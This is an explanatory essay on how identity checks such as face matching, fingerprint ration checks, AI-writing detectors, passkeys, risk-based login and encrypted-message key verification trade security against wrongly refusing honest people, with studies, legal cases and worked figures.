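Face, voice and fingerprint checks work in roughly the same way. For a face check, software turns a photo into a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares that list with one made from an earlier photo, such as a passport photo, and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the person passes.

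Two photos of the same woman never produce identical numbers, because she has aged or the light falls differently. Genuine pairs therefore get a range of scores, pairs of different people get another range, and the two overlap. Suppose 1,000 honest people and 1,000 impostors use an imaginary system:

| Cutoff (out of 100) | Impostors who pass | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1 |
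| 75 | 5 | 9 |
| 90 | 0 | 70 |

Better software and photos widen the gap between the similarity scores for two photos of the same person and those for photos of different people. With the same software and photos, moving the threshold can reduce false rejections only by allowing more false matches, or the reverse. In *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition at the US standards institute NIST, describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy.

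According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, US federal rules for online identity checks require face matching to accept at most one impostor in 10,000 and refuse fewer than 5% of honest people. The European Union's border system may accept one impostor in 2,000 but must refuse fewer than 1% of honest travellers. The European rule therefore allows five times the rate of accepted impostors but only a fifth of the rate of refused honest people.

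On good photos, the best programs do far better than either rule requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites a NIST result from March 2026 in which the leading program missed one genuine match in 500 when comparing police mugshots, with the cutoff set to accept one false match in a million. When it compared kiosk photos with visa photos, it missed about one in 30. Grother lists the remaining problems as very poor images, long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries.

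### One in 500 becomes one in ten

In an online identity check, a person usually has to photograph an identity card and take a selfie. Software then checks that the card is genuine, that the selfie shows a live person, and that the two faces match. An honest user can fail at any of these steps.

In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), the US government's General Services Administration had 3,991 people try five commercial products on their own phones. The best product rejected 10.5% of honest people, three rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

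Those rates may understate the problem, because the researchers left out people who gave up partway through, who were probably less comfortable with the technology. The rates may also overstate it, because participants weren't told whether they had passed, so those who failed had no reason to take a better photo and try again, as they would at a bank. Even so, 10% is at the lower end of the range that Gartner estimated for callers who fail security questions at the first attempt. Replacing questions with selfies may make impersonation harder without letting many more honest people through.

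### What an average conceals

A company could truthfully say that its check refuses only 1% of honest customers even if it refused 10.5% of a group making up one in twenty of them and 0.5% of the rest. That group would then account for more than half of these refusals.

NIST's tests find differences between groups, but mostly in false acceptances. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top program as of March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best programs, the rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. These ratios are uncertain because the small groups give noisy estimates and some photos may be labeled with the wrong name. The chief scientist of one face-recognition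 company estimates that the difference between racial groups in practice is about 1.5 times.

When a bank compares a customer with her passport photo, a high rate of false matches for her group leaves her less protected from a thief who resembles her. The bank could give her the same protection as other customers by raising the cutoff for a match, but it would then refuse more honest people. If it uses a single cutoff, it will refuse more honest customers in every group.

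When a shop compares its visitors with a list of suspected shoplifters, a false match harms an honest person. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid did this from 2012 to 2020, mostly in neighbourhoods with few white residents. Staff confronted customers after false matches, expelled some, and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators later banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

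Differences in false rejection are smaller in NIST's tests and depend heavily on the photography. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that weak lighting can under-expose dark skin and strong lighting can over-expose fair skin. A camera set for people of average height may also photograph very tall or very short people from a bad angle.

People taking selfies at home have less control over the conditions than an airport does. One of the five products that Fatima and colleagues tested refused 15.8% of people overall, but more than 21% of Black participants and more than 21% of those with the darkest skin. US federal rules don't allow any group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. This product would break that limit if it applied to the whole process and not just to face matching. Three other products came close to the researchers' upper limit for people with the darkest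 skin, though the differences could have been due to chance.

The product that refused more than half of its honest users met the researchers' definition of fairness because it was about equally bad for every group, but few people would want their benefits office to use it.

Age also affects how often honest people fail. Grother reports how often one face recognition program failed to find people in a collection of 1.6 million border photos when their stored picture was ten years old. It missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who had been photographed as young teenagers. It was most accurate for people photographed between the ages of 30 and 60, and some rival programs did much better with teenagers. Searching a large collection is harder than comparing two photos, but a school photo taken years ago is a poor record for either purpose.

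### The courier and the selfie

Delivery and taxi apps ask workers for selfies to check that the account holder is the person doing the work. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a sociologist, has studied these workers through interviews, surveys and their online forums. She found that they face the checks amid fast traffic and in dark parking lots, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, where she was a researcher. Watkins also urged a Canadian parliamentary committee to consider how companies use face verification on their workers. A selfie check compares one worker with one stored photo, unlike the crowd searches that most warnings about face recognition concern.

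Even a small error rate matters to someone who is checked every day. If each selfie has a one in 500 chance of failing, a courier who takes one every working day, 250 days a year, has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal in the year. If the chance is one in 30, as with the kiosk photos, she should expect about eight refusals.

Refusals will not be spread evenly among honest couriers. One whose stored photo is dark or old may fail repeatedly, while a colleague never fails. If the company treats repeated failures as a sign that somebody else is using the account, the honest couriers whom the software rejects most often will look the most suspicious.

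Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019, work he could do only through the company's app. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* describes his continual difficulties with the app's face checks. In 2021 the company removed him from the app, citing "continued mismatches", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*.

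That October he brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Uber Eats asked the employment tribunal to throw it out, but the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023, as Moss (2024) reports in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*. The case was still in its preliminary stages in March 2024, when news came that the company had settled it for an undisclosed sum.

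Manjang got his account back and went on delivering for Uber Eats. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that his union argued the number of selfies the app required amounted to racial harassment. Uber replied that its checks include "robust human review". The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* notes that the company settled without admitting liability, so no tribunal decided whether the software worked worse on Black couriers.

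To prove that it did, Manjang would probably have needed to know how often the check refused other couriers, which only the company could have told him. The union's complaint raises another problem. If an app asks some workers for selfies more often than others, those workers lose time and feel suspected even when they pass every time.

### Fingerprints for grain

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local dealers. Some dealers used to record fake sales and sell the grain privately. To stop this, state governments began requiring a member of the household to press a finger on a reader, which checked the print against the national identity system, Aadhaar. A family might fail this check because manual work had worn down someone's fingerprints, because the reader had no signal, or because nobody had linked an Aadhaar number to the family's ration card.

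Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a fingerprint requirement for collecting grain in the Indian state of Jharkhand, in an experiment that covered areas with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery decided which of 132 sub-districts would introduce the requirement first. By itself, the requirement did not reduce theft. It made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average household, and it cut benefits by about 10% for the nearly one quarter of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number.

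Later the state began using the readers' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have, and sent less to dealers who appeared to be well stocked. Theft fell a great deal, but dealers who had already sold the grain they were supposed to have left now had too little for their customers. The researchers estimate that between about a fifth and a third of the fall in the value of grain the state handed out came from smaller household rations, and the rest from reduced theft.

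The published version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. A month without rice does far more harm to a poor household than a small theft does to a state budget, so stopping two rupees of theft at the cost of one rupee of an honest family's food can be a bad bargain even if it passes the break-even rule.

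The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues complained in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, that the researchers' public summaries wrongly gave the impression that the experiment had shown fingerprint checks reduced theft. The critics are right. The lottery decided only which places got the fingerprint requirement first, and theft did not fall in those places compared with the others. The evidence for the later fall comes from comparing periods before and after the state changed its accounting, which is weaker, though a large and sudden drop is hard to explain in other ways.

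Much of the harm came from how the state managed the change. Families lost grain because of missing paperwork and dealers' old debts, problems that even a perfect fingerprint reader would not have fixed.

### People the check did not expect

Transgender customers in Britain have told reporters that bank staff blocked them on the phone because they did not sound like the sex on their file. This can happen even when the caller has answered every question correctly. Agents who judge callers by how a man or woman should sound can also block a woman with a deep voice or a man recovering from throat surgery. The check adds little security, since a thief with voice-cloning software can choose any voice.

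Online identity checks rely on records that some honest people don't have. Biometric Update's *Social Security Administration's digital wall will deny access to beneficiaries* explains that the agency's checks can draw on credit histories, past addresses and mobile phone companies' records. A widow on her son's family phone plan may fail because the phone isn't in her name. Someone who has moved often, lives in a shelter or has never borrowed money may have no records that match. Anyone who fails can go to an office, but the agency planned to cut office visits from 31 million a year to no more than 15 million.

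The article adds that more than 90% of beneficiaries belong to groups with known difficulties online, but this isn't a failure rate, because those groups include all older people, many of whom bank online without trouble. The agency forecast that, with its phone PIN, about 80 people would drop out for each one who failed. An organisation that counts only failed attempts will therefore miss most of the people who don't get through its check.

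Selfies also require a steady hand. Grother lists blur among the conditions that keep face recognition from working well, so someone with a tremor may need several attempts. A blind person may not know whether her face is in the picture.

People with hearing loss can make mistakes when they do the checking. In *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), 80 people each judged whether 30 video clips were genuine. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants mistook 29.7% of the genuine clips for fakes, while hearing participants mistook 11.2%. When only the sound was fake, hearing and hard-of-hearing participants both detected about 90% of the fakes, but deaf participants who did not use cochlear implants detected only 41.2%. A deaf father may therefore be more likely to doubt a real video message from his daughter, who would then have to prove her identity.

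### Proving that you wrote it

Students and writers now have to show that their work is their own. Software that claims to detect AI-written text also calculates a score and applies a cutoff. When it flags an honest writer, its makers call this a false positive, but the writer experiences it as a false rejection.

The best detectors have improved. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and one free one on texts of many kinds and lengths. Only Pangram could keep false accusations to 0.5% of human texts without letting much more AI writing through.

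At that rate, a university that checks 75,000 papers a year would wrongly flag 375. A student who hands in 40 honest papers during a degree would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if every paper carried the same risk. The risk is probably higher for some students. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven earlier detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, but were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Simple vocabulary and predictable phrasing made the non-native speakers' writing look machine-made.

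How much a teacher should trust a flag depends on what share of essays are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and flags 0.5% of honest ones. If 30% of essays are AI-written, only about one flagged essay in 80 is honest. If 5% are AI-written, about one flagged essay in ten is honest. Flags for cheating are therefore much more reliable than flags for bank fraud, where nearly everybody questioned is honest. But a detector's good record can make a teacher very confident in its flags, which is bad for a student who is wrongly flagged.

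In 2025 the New York Times reported that Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, received a zero for an assignment that her instructor believed a chatbot had written. The department restored her grade after she sent it a 15-page file of time-stamped screenshots and notes. For a later paper she recorded her screen for 93 minutes while she wrote, which took little effort but meant putting herself under surveillance.

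Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to the broadcaster ABC. The university called the figures overstated but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Some students had to hand over notes and their internet search histories, and one nursing student waited six months to be cleared while her transcript showed her results as withheld. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. The share of cases dismissed doesn't show how often the detector was wrong, since some guilty students may have been cleared for lack of evidence and some innocent ones may have been unable to prove their innocence.

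Gizmodo reported in 2024 that freelance writers had lost clients after AI detectors flagged their work. Writers can keep drafts as evidence, but a client can stop sending work without hearing their case. Drafts are also weaker evidence than they look, because a cheat can copy out a chatbot's essay by hand, with pauses and corrections, and an honest student who writes quickly in one sitting has little to show.

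### Suspicion without a detector

Suspicion also hurts people when nobody runs a check. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, asked 219 pairs to discuss a policy question by text message. In some pairs, one or both people could use AI-suggested replies, which made up about one message in seven. Partners who used the suggestions came across as friendlier and more cooperative, probably because the suggested replies were cheerful. But the more a person suspected that a partner was using them, the less cooperative and more domineering that partner seemed, whether or not the suspicion was correct.

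The experiment assigned the AI tool at random but not the suspicion, so dislike may have caused the suspicion. Someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that a machine is writing the messages. Suspicion and dislike probably cause each other. If suspicion does lower people's opinion of one another, a father may give his daughter less credit for an unusually polished birthday message even though she wrote every word, and she won't get a chance to show him her drafts.

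### Being believed less

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines *testimonial injustice* as prejudice leading a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. The clearest cases involve prejudice about traits such as the speaker's race, sex or class. A hearer's honest mistake doesn't count. Fricker's best-known example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant despite evidence that clears him.

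The blocked transgender caller fits this definition well. She truthfully says who she is, and the agent disbelieves her because of a stereotype about women's voices. The agent may only be following the bank's instructions, in which case much of the blame lies with whoever wrote them.

The ration case fits less well. Many dealers knew the families at the counter and could have vouched for them, but the state had stopped accepting anybody's word at ration shops, rich or poor. The wrong lies in who bore the burden of its precautions. One could argue that officials would never have imposed such a rule on wealthier people, but that prejudice would lie in the design of the check and have little to do with the families' testimony.

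Software that scores essays or faces has no opinion of the speaker, so any testimonial injustice has to come from the people who act on its scores. If a lecturer treats every flag alike, the foreign students whom the detector flags more often are unfairly burdened, but she isn't disbelieving them because of who they are. If she accepts an American student's explanation and rejects the same one from a Chinese student because she thinks the Chinese student's English is too good to be his own, she commits the injustice that Fricker describes. Whether Manjang suffered it depends largely on how the human reviewers treated his selfies and protests, which the settlement left unexamined. The people whom Hohenstein's participants suspected of using AI lost credit because of their messages, not their social identity, so Fricker's term doesn't apply to them.

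The Federation of American Scientists describes a harder case, the arrest of Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face-recognition search matched her by mistake. She was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not, but she was detained for 11 hours. The police may have trusted the program more than the footage, a mistake they could have made with anybody. Most of the nine wrongful arrests of this kind documented in the United States up to March 2026 involved Black people. This could be because officers are readier to disbelieve Black people, but the higher rate of false matches for Black faces would produce the same pattern even if officers trusted every match equally.

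## Moving the work to devices and organisations

A father who knows his daughter's voice checks her identity without asking her for anything. Voice cloning has weakened that check, but phones and computers can carry out others that ask almost as little of people, and an organisation can prove who it is before it questions a customer. Each method proves something narrower than "this is my daughter" or "this is my bank", and people get hurt when they assume it proves more than it does.

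### Passkeys

A password is a secret that its owner shares with a website, so a thief can get it from either of them. With a passkey, the website never has the secret. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) explain how this works. The owner's phone creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the secret key and gives the website the public one. At each login the website sends a challenge, usually a fresh random number. The owner unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone uses the secret key to compute a signature for the challenge. The website can use the public key to confirm that the signature came from the matching secret key, but it can't work out the secret key.

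A thief who copies the website's records therefore gets nothing he can log in with. A fake copy of the website doesn't help him either, because the browser ties each passkey to the real site's address. A customer also can't read her passkey out to a caller claiming to be from the fraud team, the way she can read out her date of birth. A passkey login proves that somebody could unlock a device holding the key.

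According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% of logins by other methods, and passkey logins took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2. The Alliance is the industry body that promotes passkeys, and the figures come from its members. The other methods included codes sent by text or email. Sasse and colleagues estimate that a practised user types a familiar password in about 10 seconds, so a passkey saves little time over a password that works. People who set up passkeys may also be more at ease with technology, and some of the failed logins probably came from thieves trying stolen passwords.

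A passkey can also replace the second step that many employers and universities add to a password. *DuoLungo* (2026) measured one such step, a notification that users tap on their phones, among 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine. The step took nearly 8 seconds on average, and 4.35% of logins failed because the user did not complete it. People found it easy but annoying.

Most logins still don't use passkeys. In a 2026 survey that Shamas (2026) reports for the FIDO Alliance, 49% of people said they used passkeys whenever they could or most of the time. Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager, puts the share of logins made with passkeys below three in ten even at Google, where the share is highest. People may overstate their use, and many websites don't offer passkeys. Jadhav (2026) reports that the British government began adding them in September 2026 to GOV.UK One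 Login, which has more than 23 million users.

### Lost phones and shared phones

Someone whose passkey exists on only one phone loses the login if she loses the phone. Apple, Google and other providers can copy passkeys between a person's devices through an online account. This lets her restore them on a new phone, but a thief who takes over the account may get them all.

People who lose every device and forget every password need another way to get back into their accounts. *SoK* (2024), a review of login methods, concludes that the only dependable way is to name friends or relatives who can vouch for them. In some versions, any one of those friends or relatives can give the account owner a code that restores access.

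Account recovery through a relative can bring back the phone call that passkeys seemed to make unnecessary. Suppose a daughter loses her phone and laptop in a fire, then rings her father from a neighbour's house to ask for the recovery code. He has to decide whether the voice is hers, and if he mistakes a thief for his daughter, the thief can get into her account. A family code word would be useful because such calls are rare and a mistake could be serious.

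Passkeys also treat anyone who can unlock a device as its owner, and a controlling partner often knows the PIN or can demand it. *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 services for this danger. In the worst cases, an abuser could keep getting into an account and the victim could not secure it.

Even where the tools exist, people struggle to use them. In the 2026 study, Daffalla and colleagues added an intruder's passkey to test accounts at Google, PayPal and LinkedIn and asked 31 people, including seven who advise abuse victims about technology, to investigate. Twenty needed help to identify the intruder's passkey. Fully securing an account meant removing that passkey, changing the password and ending the intruder's open sessions, and nobody did all three unaided. Some thought a new password would cancel the passkey. Google labelled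 both the owner's and the intruder's passkeys "iCloud Keychain", and one participant took them for a single passkey on two devices. The researchers stepped in whenever somebody got stuck, so a few might have succeeded alone with more time.

*The State of Passkeys* tested 103 websites and found flaws on 18 that let an attacker take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock users out. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons looked at 111 websites and found that setting up, using and removing a passkey varied a great deal, so someone who has learned how to remove a passkey from one site may have to learn again at the next.

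### Questions only when a login looks unusual

With risk-based login, a website asks for more proof only when something looks odd. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2020) explain in *More Than Just Good Passwords?* that the website records features of each login, such as the device, place and time, and computes a risk score by comparing them with the user's earlier logins. If the score is low, the password is enough. If it is medium, the website typically asks for a code sent by email, and if it is high, the website can refuse the login.

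One way to compute a login's risk score is to divide how common each feature is in all logins by how common it is in the user's own, then multiply the ratios. Suppose 5% of all logins come from Leeds, and 80% of one user's do. That ratio is 1/16. If her model of phone accounts for 2% of all logins and 80% of hers, its ratio is 1/40, and her usual score is 1/640. Now suppose she goes on holiday to Lisbon and logs in on an unfamiliar laptop. Lisbon accounts for 0.5% of all logins and, allowing for a rare trip, 0.05% of hers, a ratio of 10. If the laptop's ratio is 4, her score is 40, about 25,000 times higher than usual.

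Wiefling and colleagues tested the idea on 65 people aged 19 to 33, who logged in to a file-storage website for seven tasks, using three devices in two rooms. One group needed an emailed code at every login, a second only on a new device, a third only in a new place, and a fourth never. The typical login took 42 seconds with a code and 11 without. At that pace, seven logins take about five minutes if each needs a code and under two minutes if only one does. Both groups with occasional codes found logging in less annoying than the group that always needed a code did, and felt about as secure. In interviews, 28 of the 32 people in those two groups connected the extra step with a change of device or place.

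The website in the experiment never refused anyone outright, so the study doesn't measure the most serious harm, which is locking out an honest user who gets a high risk score. Wiefling and colleagues write that refusals should be rare for this reason.

Risk scores are lower for people with regular lives. A woman who has left a violent husband may log in on a borrowed phone, from a strange town, late at night, all of which raise her score when she most needs her money. Her husband would get a low score if he logged in at home on the laptop she left behind.

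### Comparing security codes

WhatsApp, Signal and similar apps encrypt messages so that only the recipient can read them. But the sender's phone gets the recipient's public key from the company's server, and an attacker who controlled the server could supply his own key instead. He could then read each message and pass it on without either person noticing. Traditionally, the two people guard against this by comparing a long code, which Signal calls a safety number, in person or over a separate channel. If the codes match, nobody has swapped the keys.

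In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked 12 pairs of people who knew each other to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. They told the pairs to make sure they had the right person and that nobody else could read the messages. Only two pairs found and completed the key comparison, and the success rate across the apps was 14%. The others improvised, for example by making video calls or asking questions that only the right person should be able to answer.

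Another 24 pairs first read slides explaining that they had to compare keys, and 79% of them succeeded. They took 3.2 minutes on average to find the comparison and another 7.8 to finish it. *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Signal with added prompts and a simpler comparison. Thirty new pairs completed the comparison faster with this version, but many were still unsure what the comparison was for.

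The pairs who made video calls could see that the friend was there, but this did not rule out an attacker in the middle. Such an attacker can relay a genuine call as easily as a message and still read the card number.

Software can now do the comparison. WhatsApp introduced automatic checking with no extra steps for users (Meta, 2023), and Meta later extended it to Messenger (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*, 2025). Signal followed in August 2026. Its users open a contact's safety number and tap "Verify automatically", and a green tick appears if the check succeeds (Signal, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*).

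These systems log each account's public key in a way that prevents the company from quietly altering old entries. A user's phone can check its entry for a key it did not create. Outside auditors check that the log stays consistent and that the company shows everyone the same version. The security firm Trail of Bits (2026) wrote one of Signal's three auditing programs from scratch so that it would not depend on Signal's code. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* reports that almost nobody compared the numbers by hand, so the gain is large.

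The log shows that a key belongs to a phone number, but not that the number belongs to the person the user has in mind. If a thief writes to a mother from a new number, saying "Mum, I dropped my phone", and she runs the automatic check, it may well succeed, because nobody is intercepting her messages to the thief. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* also warns that the check may stop being available after a contact changes number, and recommends comparing the codes by hand.

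### Vouching by social media profile

Another proposal lets people recognise a contact's social media accounts instead of comparing digits. The app shows the accounts linked to the contact, the user confirms that they look right, and the app checks that the key advertised there matches the one from the server. For *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!*, Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019) built this into Signal and tested it with 42 people, who found it convenient. Haring, Tiefenau and colleagues (2024) pointed out that nobody attacked the system during that study.

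In November 2026, Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena attacked a version of this approach in *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*. They asked 30 people to decide whether the profiles on screen belonged to a contact called Bob. Sometimes the server supplied fake accounts with Bob's picture and name, and sometimes profiles of unrelated people. About 83% of the participants reported proficient security skills.

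| Profiles shown | Accepted | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's reference accounts | 96% | 30.9 seconds |
| Fake accounts copying Bob | 93% | 30.8 seconds |
| Unrelated people | 2% | 12.9 seconds |

Afterwards, no participant reported suspecting the fake accounts. About a quarter had opened the linked accounts on every trial, and the attack still mostly succeeded against them.

Skill could hardly have affected the 93% figure, which Alatawi and colleagues treat as a lower bound because less skilled people should do no better. The fakes matched the reference accounts on everything the app displayed, the researchers had created both sets, and the participants knew nothing else about Bob. A father might notice a strange account because he knows which ones his daughter uses. The experiment still shows that care can't make up for missing information, and a journalist meeting a new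 source would have as little information as these participants.

### When the organisation goes first

A bank can also prove its own identity before it asks for the customer's, for example by authenticating its phone number. In the United States, large phone companies have had to sign calls digitally since 2021 under the STIR/SHAKEN system. The caller's phone company gives each signature one of three grades. The top grade means that the company knows the caller and that the caller may use the number shown. The middle grade means only that it knows the caller, and the lowest records only where the call entered the network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature, and the recipient's phone may display a tick.

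Signing calls makes it harder to fake a number, as the CISPA researchers did when their cloned calls appeared to come from a friend's phone, but it doesn't show whether the caller is honest. A thief can rent a number legitimately and get the top grade for it, so a tick beside an unfamiliar number is no reason to trust the caller. Signatures also disappear when a call crosses older equipment that can't carry them, so a call from an honest caller may arrive without one.

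Some banks use their own apps instead. In 2023 the British bank Monzo added a screen that shows whether the bank is currently on the phone to the customer. If the caller says he is from Monzo and the screen shows no call, he is lying. The customer doesn't have to accuse anyone, hang up or wait in a queue, and the caller can't control what the screen shows.

As with the authentication code tested in Nigeria, the weak point is that the customer has to remember to check the app. The thief can also tell her that his department's calls don't appear there. Customers without a smartphone get no protection. An app like this would still help pensioners who get a call about the Social Security Administration's PIN, if they can use the app.

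### Phones that answer for their owners

Google has offered call screening on its Pixel phones since 2018, and Apple added it to iPhones in 2025. A recorded voice answers calls from unknown numbers and asks who is calling and why. The owner reads the answer on the screen before deciding whether to pick up.

Screening saves the owner from asking a stranger to justify himself. It probably offends few people too, because every unknown caller hears the same recording. For older people who ignore unknown numbers, as some of LaRubbio's participants did, it may reduce the risk of missing a hospital's call.

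Call screening doesn't prove who is calling, because the software doesn't check the answers to its questions. It will stop many automated calls and put off some thieves, but a determined thief can claim to be the owner's grandson. Saved numbers normally ring straight through, so a thief who fakes one avoids the questions. A real grandson calling from a borrowed phone, however, has to explain his emergency to a recording.

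### Proving that one is a person

A website that wants to keep out automated accounts doesn't need to know its visitors' names. Websites used to set puzzles, such as reading distorted letters, but *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites research in which software solved these faster and more accurately than people. It describes an alternative in which an issuer, such as a government or a company, examines evidence once, perhaps a passport or an iris scan, and gives the person a digital credential. She can then show any participating website that she holds a valid credential without revealing who she is. This relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. World ID, which scans irises with a device called the Orb, works in a similar way.

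A credential that shows its holder is a person can limit how many accounts one person opens. It doesn't help a father who doubts a call, because the thief is also a person and could hold a valid credential. A legitimate holder can also sell her credential, lend it or let a computer program use it.

Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people in the United States and Europe, most with a background in technology. Some welcomed the idea, including a gamer tired of playing against machines and a woman who thought bots were taking her places in paid surveys. Others worried about the power of the few institutions that would issue credentials. One reasoned that if the company could recognise her iris later, it must have kept some of the data. She also objected to travelling to be scanned.

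Recovering an account can be hard here too. Ide and Sharma quote a user of BrightID, a system in which people vouch for one another, who complained that anyone without recovery contacts had to abandon their account and create a new one. A system meant to give each person only one credential can't let people start afresh so easily, because a cheat would do the same to get a second one.

### What the person checked can't see

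An invisible check still monitors people, requires their data and can reject them without explanation. How much this matters depends on where the data goes.

Passkeys reveal little about a user, because the phone compares the fingerprint itself and the website gets only a signature. Automatic key checking mostly uses records that a messaging company needs anyway to deliver messages. Risk-based login, however, requires the website to track a user's habits to detect changes in them. These records show when she is usually awake and when she travels. Someone who hides her location to protect her privacy looks unusual and gets more questions.

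Refusals are the harder problem. A customer who fails a security question knows what she was asked and may find the right answer, but a customer refused because of a risk score may not know that the score exists. Companies have a reason not to explain these refusals, since a thief who learned that the unfamiliar laptop was the reason would disguise it next time. But an honest customer could use the same information to correct the mistake, and the agent she phones may see only that the system refused her.

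Making a check invisible removes the insult of being asked, but people may resent finding out later. A bank that records logins only to catch thieves passes Baier's test, because it can say so openly. Some people want to see the check. Wiefling's participants felt safer because of the emailed code, though one of them called it annoying, and Ide and Sharma cite a study in which people were dissatisfied with invisible tests for bots, although these took less effort than visible ones.

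| Method | Cost that mostly disappears | Cost that moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Remembering and typing secrets | Recovery after losing a device, removing an intruder's key |
| Risk-based login | Most emailed codes | Records of habits, unexplained refusals |
| Automatic key checking | Comparing long codes | Little, apart from reliance on the company and its auditors |
| Call confirmation in an app | Hanging up and ringing the bank | Having the app and remembering to look |
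| Call screening | Questioning strangers oneself | Honest callers explain themselves to a recording |
| Personhood credential | Puzzles and repeated identity checks | Enrolment, recovery, reliance on the issuer |

When identity checks move to devices and organisations, the burden often falls on fewer people. Suppose a passkey saves 22.7 seconds per login, based on the FIDO Alliance's figures. Someone who logs in 300 times a year would save nearly two hours. If one user in 200 gets locked out each year and spends three hours recovering, the average loss is 54 seconds per user. The other 199 save time overall, but the user who gets locked out loses more time than she saved, and if she never gets back in, she may also lose years of family photographs.

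## Making the remaining checks acceptable

Some checks can't move to a phone or an app, so one person still has to question another. A finance clerk has to find out whether her director really wants the money sent, and a father may get a desperate call from a number he doesn't know. But the people who set up a check decide whom it covers, what the asker says, and what happens to an honest person who fails.

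### Tying the check to the request

If a company rings back about every change of bank details, a supplier of twenty years cannot infer from the call that the staff distrust him, as he could if they rang only when suspicious. Ringing about every change can also meet both conditions that made control acceptable in the Mannheim experiment, because it covers everybody and protects the company's own money.

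A company that can't afford to check everybody can add random checks to the suspicious cases, and say openly that it does both. Let *s* be the share of requests that look suspicious and *r* the share of the others that the clerk checks at random. The chance that she suspected the person she is checking is then

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*).

If 2% of requests look suspicious and an employee checks only those, all of her checks are prompted by suspicion. If she also checks a random tenth of the rest, the share falls to 17%, but she makes 118 calls per thousand requests instead of 20. Random checks are a poor defence against a good impostor, because nine in ten of the requests that raise no suspicion still go through unchecked. It is better to check every request to change bank details.

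At Ben Gurion, Israel's main airport, staff ask every passenger a standard set of questions, which takes about 30 seconds, and choose some passengers for a more thorough search. The airport authority does not publicly acknowledge that ethnicity plays any part in the choice. In *Going beyond Ascribed Identities*, Hasisi and Weisburd (2011) surveyed 308 Jewish and 306 Arab citizens of Israel who had just passed through security there.

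| | Jewish passengers | Arab passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff opened a suitcase | 10% | 46% |
| Felt that staff treated them differently from others | 13% | 33% |
| Felt humiliated | 6% | 19% |
| Felt intimidated | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted the security inspectors | 85% | 65% |

Few passengers objected to security itself. About 80% of the Arab passengers and 88% of the Jewish ones said the check made them feel safer on the flight.

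On a five-point scale, Arab passengers' trust in the inspectors was 0.61 points lower on average. The gap shrank to 0.12, which was not statistically significant, once Hasisi and Weisburd accounted for passengers' backgrounds, their views of security, whether they felt singled out or humiliated, and whether staff had opened a suitcase. They conclude that most of the difference comes from how the airport treats people, not directly from ethnicity. This is encouraging because an airport can change its procedures. But ethnicity still mattered, because staff opened Arab passengers' suitcases more often.

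About 60% of the people approached for the survey refused to take part, and passengers who already distrusted the inspectors may have found the same treatment more humiliating. A later study, *Mitigating the consequences of invasive security practices* (2021), gives some support to the view that the treatment itself did harm. It found that Arab citizens felt better about the screening after the airport dropped one practice that had caused significant emotional harm. The study compared passengers without assigning them at random, so other changes at the airport could have contributed.

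### Explaining the check

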